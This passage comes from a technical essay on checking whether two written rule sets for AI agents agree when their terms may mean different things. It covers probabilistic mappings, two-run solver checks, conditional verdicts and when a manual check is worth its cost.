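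Large comparisons can have too many support sets to list. The reviewer can stop early, since leaving some out can only make the estimate of agreement too low.

### Several possible mappings for one term

So far, each mapping has been either correct or false. Dong and colleagues developed a richer model for databases, in which a probabilistic schema mapping is a list of possible mappings whose probabilities add up to 1. One of their examples has a table with three columns that could each contain a person's mailing address:

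| Person | Current address (0.5) | Permanent address (0.4) | Email address (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Mountain View | Sunnyvale | alice@ |
| Bob | Sunnyvale | Sunnyvale | bob@ |

The number beside each column is the probability that the column is the right one. A user asks for all mailing addresses, and we want to know the probability that "Sunnyvale" is among the answers.

Dong and colleagues distinguish two ways to interpret the uncertainty. Under by-table semantics, one column is right for everybody, but we don't know which. "Sunnyvale" is an answer if the right column is the current or the permanent address, so its probability is 0.9. Under by-tuple semantics, the right column can differ from row to row, since Alice may get her post at her current address and Bob at his permanent one. Alice's row then gives "Sunnyvale" with probability 0.4 and Bob's with probability 0.9, so the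 probability that at least one of them does is $1-0.6\times 0.1=0.94$. Dong and colleagues leave the choice between the two interpretations to the application.

By-table answers are fairly quick to compute. The program answers the query once for each possible mapping and adds up the probabilities of the mappings that give a particular answer. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the data and the mapping. Under by-tuple semantics, each row can have its own mapping, so three possible mappings and 20 rows already allow about 3.5 billion combinations. Dong and colleagues prove that finding the probability of an answer is then #P-complete in the size of the data. This makes it one of the hardest problems in a class of counting problems, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving it. The time still grows only polynomially with the size of the mapping.

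This result is about the worst case. Listing the possible answers without their probabilities takes only polynomial time, and so does finding the probabilities when a query involves a single uncertain table, as in the example. The difficulty arises when queries combine tables. For a query asking whether anybody lives in a "high-tech city", multiplying and adding the separate probabilities gives 1.152, while going through the combinations gives the correct answer, 0.864.

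The by-table method also works for two specifications. Suppose the reviewer assigns a probability of 0.90 to A and B using "irreversible" in the same sense, 0.08 to A's sense being narrower, and 0.02 to the two senses only overlapping. The solver runs once under each assumption. If it proves equivalence only when the senses are equal, the probability of agreement is at least 0.90. If another rule makes the narrower sense harmless, the solver also proves equivalence in that case, and the lower bound rises to 0.98. Listing the alternatives can therefore recover some of the agreement that is missed when the mapping is treated only as correct or false.

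For ten terms with three possible relations each, the list has 59,049 combinations. Dong and colleagues show that the program can store much less if the terms fall into independent groups, because it can multiply the groups' probabilities. They also show that the probability of each pair of columns is enough on its own for queries about one column, but not always for queries about several. That is why ten separate confidences of 0.95 didn't give us a single probability for the verdict.

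### One term in several clauses

Dong and colleagues' distinction raises a question about terms that occur more than once. The distinction applies only by analogy, because clauses in a specification are not rows in a database, and the complexity results for databases may not carry over.

Suppose "irreversible" occurs in three clauses of A, and in the corresponding clauses of B, that require the agent to get approval for irreversible actions, log them and warn the user about them. The reviewer is 90% confident in the mapping. If each specification uses the word in one sense throughout, the mapping is either right for all three clauses or wrong for all three, so the probability that it is right everywhere is still 0.90. This resembles by-table semantics.

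If different people drafted the clauses without a glossary, the word may mean something different in each. The approval clause might be about what the agent can undo, and the warning clause about what the user can undo. If the mapping has a 0.90 probability of being right for each clause, independently of the others, the probability that it is right for all three is only $0.90^3\approx 0.73$. Without independence, that probability could be as low as 0.70.

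The expected number of matching clauses is 2.7 out of three in both cases, so counting matches won't reveal this difference. *Aggregate Query Answering under Uncertain Schema Mappings* (Gal, Martinez and colleagues, 2009) shows that database counts can be computed in polynomial time under both by-table and by-tuple semantics. Even if an average count is easy to compute, it can't replace the probability that every clause matches.

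A real document is likely to fall between the two cases. A glossary definition is good evidence that a term has one sense throughout, unless a clause says "for the purposes of this section". Where the sense may vary, the reviewer should give the term a separate symbol in each clause, such as "irreversible for approval" and "irreversible for logging", and map each symbol on its own. A single symbol would give the term the same sense everywhere, so the solver could not find a difference that arises because the approval and warning clauses use the term differently.

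## What should a verdict of agreement say when mappings are in doubt?

A reviewer who maps each symbol separately ends up with many mappings and reliable probabilities for few of them. Sorting the mappings into three groups is usually easier than estimating probabilities, and it is enough for a useful verdict. A mapping is certain if the reviewer sees no point in checking it further, for example because both glossaries give the same definition. It is plausible if it may well be correct but nobody has confirmed it. It is rejected if somebody has found a case that one term covers and the other doesn't.

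### Two runs of the solver

The reviewer has the solver search twice for a distinguishing situation. The strict run uses only the certain mappings, and the generous run adds all the plausible ones. Both runs leave out rejected mappings, but a one-way mapping between two terms may still be certain even if the reviewer rejects their equality.

| Strict run | Generous run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | The specifications agree, whichever plausible mappings are correct |
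| Differ | Differ | They differ, whichever plausible mappings are correct |
| Differ | Agree | The reviewer can claim agreement only if the named mappings hold |
| Agree | Differ | Cannot occur |

The outcome in the last row can't occur because an added mapping can only remove differences. If a tool reports it anyway, the tool may be replacing terms instead of adding axioms, or it may have timed out in the strict run and counted the timeout as agreement.

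For the same reason, the reviewer needs only two runs to cover every combination of plausible mappings, even when ten mappings, each either correct or false, give 1,024 combinations. If the strict run finds no difference, adding some of the plausible mappings can't create one, and if the generous run finds a difference, leaving some of them out can't remove it.

When only the generous run ends in agreement, the reviewer should name the plausible mappings that the proof uses. The solver can list them in an unsatisfiable core. If one of these mappings is false, the specifications might still agree, but the reviewer has no proof that they do.

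Database researchers make a similar distinction when they don't know which of several versions of the data is right. In *Efficient Approximation of Certain and Possible Answers for Ranking and Window Queries* (2023), an answer is certain if it appears in every possible version and possible if it appears in at least one. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016) uses the idea in a program that learns to translate questions into logic. The program answers only if all the mappings that fit its training examples give the same output, and otherwise returns "don't know".

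That method assumes that the right mapping is among the ones the program considers. A verdict of disagreement here depends on a similar assumption. If the reviewer left a correct mapping off the list, a spurious difference can appear in both runs, so somebody should still look at the situation the solver found.

There is also a precedent for naming the conditions of a verdict. *Conditional Model Checking* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) proposed that a program verifier that can't finish should return a condition, as weak as possible, under which its result holds, instead of reporting a failure. In one of the paper's examples, a program has a loop of a million steps in one branch and multiplies two variables in the other. One tool verifies the loop and returns the multiplication as an open condition, which another tool then checks. Neither tool could verify the whole program alone.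 In a comparison of specifications, the named mappings are the part left to check, and the reviewer can pass them to somebody who knows both organisations.

### The two runs on "irreversible"

Suppose the reviewer of A and B hasn't read the glossaries yet. The rule has two terms to map, "irreversible" and "approval", and each plausibly means the same in both texts. The strict run uses no mappings and finds a difference, while the generous run assumes both mappings and finds none. At this stage, the reviewer can claim only that A and B agree if each term means the same in both texts.

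The glossaries then settle the mapping for "irreversible". The administrator's file shows that A and B use the word in different senses. But as long as both glossaries use "undo" in the same sense, whatever is irreversible in A's sense is also irreversible in B's, so this one-way mapping joins the certain mappings. Suppose neither glossary defines "approval", so it remains plausible that A and B mean the same thing by it. Both runs now find a difference. In the generous run, the difference is an unapproved deletion of the administrator's file, so A and B are not equivalent.

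A hospital with rule A may have a narrower question, which is whether a vendor's agent that obeys B could ever do something that A forbids. The program can answer this by testing the two halves of the formula $D$ separately:

| Question | Strict run | Generous run |
|---|---|---|
| Can A forbid an action that B allows? | Yes | No |
| Can B forbid an action that A allows? | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" in the first row could be an email to a customer that an ordinary user has approved, if such an approval counts only under B. Equating the two senses of "approval" rules out this case, but the hospital doesn't need full equality. Because A's trigger is narrower, B forbids everything A forbids as long as every approval that counts under B also counts under A. Beyer and colleagues would look for this weaker condition, and the vendor can probably confirm it more easily than full equality.

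### When the generous run is misleading

The generous run has more mappings than the other run, so it is more likely to rule out too much. If it ends in agreement, the reviewer should run the solver again without the claim that the specifications differ and ask for an example of each kind of action that the rules cover, such as an unapproved irreversible action. If no example can exist, the agreement is vacuous.

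This would have exposed the mistake with the social media and message board agents, where equating both "post" and "internal message" made posts impossible. Since the two mappings can't both be correct, the reviewer should do a separate generous run for each. Both runs then show that one specification forbids posts and the other allows them.

The reviewer also needs separate runs when one term has several candidate counterparts. Suppose B has rules about both "irreversible" and "unrecoverable" actions, and the reviewer doesn't know which corresponds to A's "irreversible". Using both equalities in one run would make B's two terms equal and erase a distinction in B. The by-table semantics of Dong and colleagues fits this case because it assumes that one of the candidates is right and we don't know which. If the runs for both candidates end in agreement, the choice between them doesn't affect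 the verdict. If only one run does, the reviewer has to name its candidate in the verdict.

*Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, describes a service that reports competing readings in a useful form. The service checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy, using several language models to translate each answer into logic. If too few models agree, the service shows up to two competing translations, with scenarios that illustrate how they differ. It ranks this result as more serious than an answer that breaks the policy. It also has a separate result, "impossible", for contradictory premises or rules, so a contradiction doesn't count as a pass.

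However, the recommended repair for ambiguous translations can introduce a false mapping. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends merging variables that overlap, such as "tenureMonths" and "monthsOfService", into one that counts months of continuous employment. This is right if the company's handbook uses both phrases for the same number. But suppose an employee worked there for ten months, left, and returned six months ago. If parental leave requires 12 months, she qualifies by total service, which is 16 months, but not by continuous employment, which is six. After the merger, the models have only one variable to use, so the warning will probably disappear even if the merger was a mistake.

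### A checker that can leave a case open

*Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker called ACE that certifies two statements as equivalent or inequivalent, or returns "inconclusive". The statements are mathematical theorems in Lean, the proof language described earlier, not rules for AI systems.

ACE's criterion is stricter than logical equivalence, which holds between any two proven theorems. If two statements have premises, ACE requires their premises to be equivalent and their conclusions to be equivalent, with the same matching of variables throughout. For example, "if $n$ is even, then $n^2$ is even" and "if $n^2$ is odd, then $n$ is odd" are logically equivalent, but they fail ACE's criterion because one assumes that $n$ is even and the other that $n^2$ is odd. For statements without premises, ACE compares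 the relation, such as "equals" or "is less than", and the expressions on each side of it.

ACE first tries to prove that at least one permitted matching of variables meets the criterion. If it can't, it tries to prove that every matching fails. If any matching remains unresolved, it returns "inconclusive". Many checkers skip this step and treat a failed proof of equivalence as a difference.

Yu and colleagues tested ACE on ProofNetVerif, the collection that Li and colleagues also used. They first audited the pairs that the collection labels as equivalent, with GPT-6 Astra proposing classifications and people reviewing them. The audit confirmed 787 pairs and disputed 340. The ranges in the table cover three different programs for finding the proofs:

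| Pairs | Certified equivalent | Certified inequivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as equivalent (787) | 56.5–58.6% | 31.8–31.9% | 9.5–11.7% |
| Disputed (340) | 0.3% | 81.8–83.2% | 16.5–17.9% |
| Labelled inequivalent (2,236) | 0.1–0.2% | 88.8–90.2% | 9.7–11.0% |

Overall, ACE left about 10% to 12% of the pairs open. On 50 pairs that differed by one small change in meaning, such as an extra assumption that a group is commutative, it left 26% open, rejected 74% and certified none as equivalent. So a cautious checker may leave to people the cases that most need a decision.

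The choice of proof program had little effect on ACE's mistakes. With GPT-5.6 Luna, ACE left fewer pairs unresolved than with Aesop, a conventional proof-search program, and still accepted only about 0.2% of the pairs labelled inequivalent. The older checker BEq+, which relies on logical equivalence, accepted 2 of these pairs by default and 16 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Yu and colleagues conclude that a better prover can't make up for an unsuitable criterion.

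ACE doesn't solve the mapping problem, because both statements take their predicates from Lean's shared library. It returns "inconclusive" when a search doesn't finish, whereas the two-run procedure gives a conditional verdict when there is doubt about how terms map, even if both searches finish. Comparing specifications requires both kinds of answer. For example, if the strict run finds a difference and the generous run times out, the reviewer can't claim even conditional agreement.

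### When is a manual check worth its cost?

A conditional verdict leaves the reviewer with a choice between accepting the agreement and checking it by hand. Suppose a false verdict of agreement costs 100, a check costs 5, and the check always reveals the truth. If the specifications agree with probability $p$, accepting without a check has an expected cost of $100(1-p)$. This is less than 5 only if

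$$p > 1-\frac{5}{100}=0.95$$

If a false verdict causes a loss of 1,000 instead, the threshold rises to 0.995. With the original loss, a check that would reveal only 80% of false agreements is worth less, and the threshold falls to about 0.94.

The reviewer also has to decide which mappings to check first. When a proof needs every mapping, one false mapping breaks it, so the reviewer can stop at the first failure. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of research on such tests, gives the order that minimizes expected effort. The mappings are checked in increasing order of $c_i/q_i$, where $c_i$ is the effort of checking mapping $i$ and $q_i$ is the probability that it is false.

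It takes only two mappings to see why. Checking mapping 1 first costs $c_1$, plus $c_2$ if mapping 1 turns out to be correct. So it is better to start with mapping 1 if

$$c_1+(1-q_1)c_2 < c_2+(1-q_2)c_1,\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \frac{c_1}{q_1}<\frac{c_2}{q_2}$$

If all checks take the same amount of time, this means checking the weakest mapping first. But a two-minute phone call about a fairly safe mapping can be worth making before an hour's work on a doubtful one. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), several researchers discovered the rule independently in the 1960s.

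Starting with the weakest mapping also helps the reviewer reach the threshold sooner. Suppose a proof needs three independent mappings, which are correct with probabilities 0.80, 0.97 and 0.99. The probability that all three are correct is about 0.77, so the reviewer should check at least one. Confirming the weakest raises this probability to 0.96, which is high enough to accept the verdict. Confirming the strongest would raise it only to 0.78.

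This order applies only when a proof needs every mapping, which was not the case in the earlier example with two alternative signatures. It also assumes that mappings fail independently. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when they don't, so no efficient general method is known. A reviewer can still look for common causes of failure, since checking "undo" may settle every term the glossaries define through it.

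If a check shows that a mapping is false, the reviewer should replace it with the correct relation and run the solver again.

### Does caution bring back spurious disagreement?

Someone could object that this procedure just replaces hidden disagreement with spurious disagreement. ACE's results partly support the objection, since it certified about 32% of the confirmed equivalent pairs as inequivalent. In one such pair, one statement describes an element as nilpotent and the other gives the definition, that some power of the element is zero. ACE rejects the pair because the definition introduces an extra variable, the exponent, which has no counterpart in the first statement.

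The two-run procedure avoids many of these false alarms because a difference that only the strict run finds doesn't count as a disagreement. For instance, before anybody has read the glossaries of A and C, the strict run finds an action that is irreversible but not permanent. The generous run treats the two terms as equivalent and finds no difference. The reviewer then has to decide only once whether the terms mean the same thing, even if they occur in forty clauses. False alarms return if the reviewer rejects plausible mappings without a counterexample or never thinks of them.

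Open questions still take time, and figures in *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) help to estimate how much. The paper's checker compares a language model's translation of an English sentence into logic with readings from a hand-written grammar, and it abstains when it can't reach a conclusion. Clark and Katz used it to filter the input to a reasoning program on three sets of logic questions. Under the strict policy, the program answered a question only if the checker had certified the translation of every sentence in it. Under a looser policy, the program could also use uncertified translations, but only where necessary.

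Every answer under the strict policy was correct, but one uncertified sentence was enough to leave a question open. The table applies the costs from the decision rule, with 100 for a wrong answer and 5 for a person to settle an open question:

| Questions | Strict: left open | Strict: average cost | Looser: wrong | Looser: left open | Looser: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 74.5% | 3.7 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 11.3 |
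| RuleTaker | 29.8% | 1.5 | 3.8% | 3.4% | 3.9 |
| PrOntoQA | 43.3% | 2.2 | About 0% | 12.6% | 0.6 |

The cautious policy has a lower total penalty on two of the three sets, including the one where it leaves three quarters of the questions open. On PrOntoQA, the uncertified translations caused almost no errors, so abstaining mostly wasted effort. These are simple, artificial puzzles translated by small models, and the result depends on the assumed penalties. If the penalty for settling an open question were 20 instead of 5, the looser policy would also do slightly better on ProofWriter. A team that compares many specifications could make the same calculation with its own records.

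### Are the confidence figures precise enough?

Another objection is that a threshold of 0.95 suggests more precision than anybody has. The confidence score in the AWS service, for example, runs from 0 to 1, but it is the share of the models whose translations are equivalent. If a service used three models, its score could take only a few values, and thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 would have the same effect. A score of 1.0 means that all the models agreed, but they could all have made the same mistake.

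Small errors in $p$ do little harm to the decision rule. If the true probability is 0.93, skipping the check has an expected loss of 7, compared with 5 for checking. If it is 0.97, checking has a loss of 5, compared with an expected 3 for skipping, so either mistake adds 2. But if mappings with a score of 0.97 are correct only 60% of the time, relying on the score and skipping the check has an expected loss of 40 instead of 5. Checking a sample of mappings by hand therefore helps reviewers much more than estimating $p$ to a second decimal place.

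Some uncertainty remains after the mappings are sorted into groups. If a proof needs ten "certain" mappings and each has a 0.99 probability of being correct, the probability of agreement is only guaranteed to be at least 0.90. Each mapping would need a probability of 0.995 for the guarantee to reach the 0.95 threshold. To check whether the verdict depends on judging a particular mapping certain, the reviewer can move it to the plausible group and repeat the strict run.

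### A model verdict

A reader can question a mapping only if the reviewer has written it down. The certificates in *FOL-Proof* are a good model because they record the original sentence, the formula, the matches between names, the assumptions and the solver's result. Clark and Katz match names only by spelling or dictionary form. That method would still pair A's "irreversible" with B's, but the certificate would record the pairing.

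The reviewer should also state what the comparison left out. AWS warns that a "valid" result covers only the parts of a text that the models translated. Its example is a student who claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The service might accept the claim if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

The verdict should also list the tested cases, so that a reader can notice which kinds are missing. Matching results on those cases don't prove equivalence. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) is about a similar problem, in which a faulty formalization gets the same solver verdict as the reference without being equivalent to it.

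The comparison of A and B originally ended with the single line "A and B are equivalent". A better verdict would be:

> B forbids everything that A forbids, provided that every approval that counts under B also counts under A. Nobody has confirmed that condition. The verdict also relies on a one-way mapping from the glossaries, in which whatever is irreversible in A's sense is irreversible in B's. That mapping holds as long as both glossaries use "undo" in the same sense. The specifications are not equivalent, because only B forbids the agent to delete a file without approval when an administrator can restore it but the agent can't. We tested that deletion, an edit to a draft and an email to a customer, all without approval, but we have not tested any approved action.
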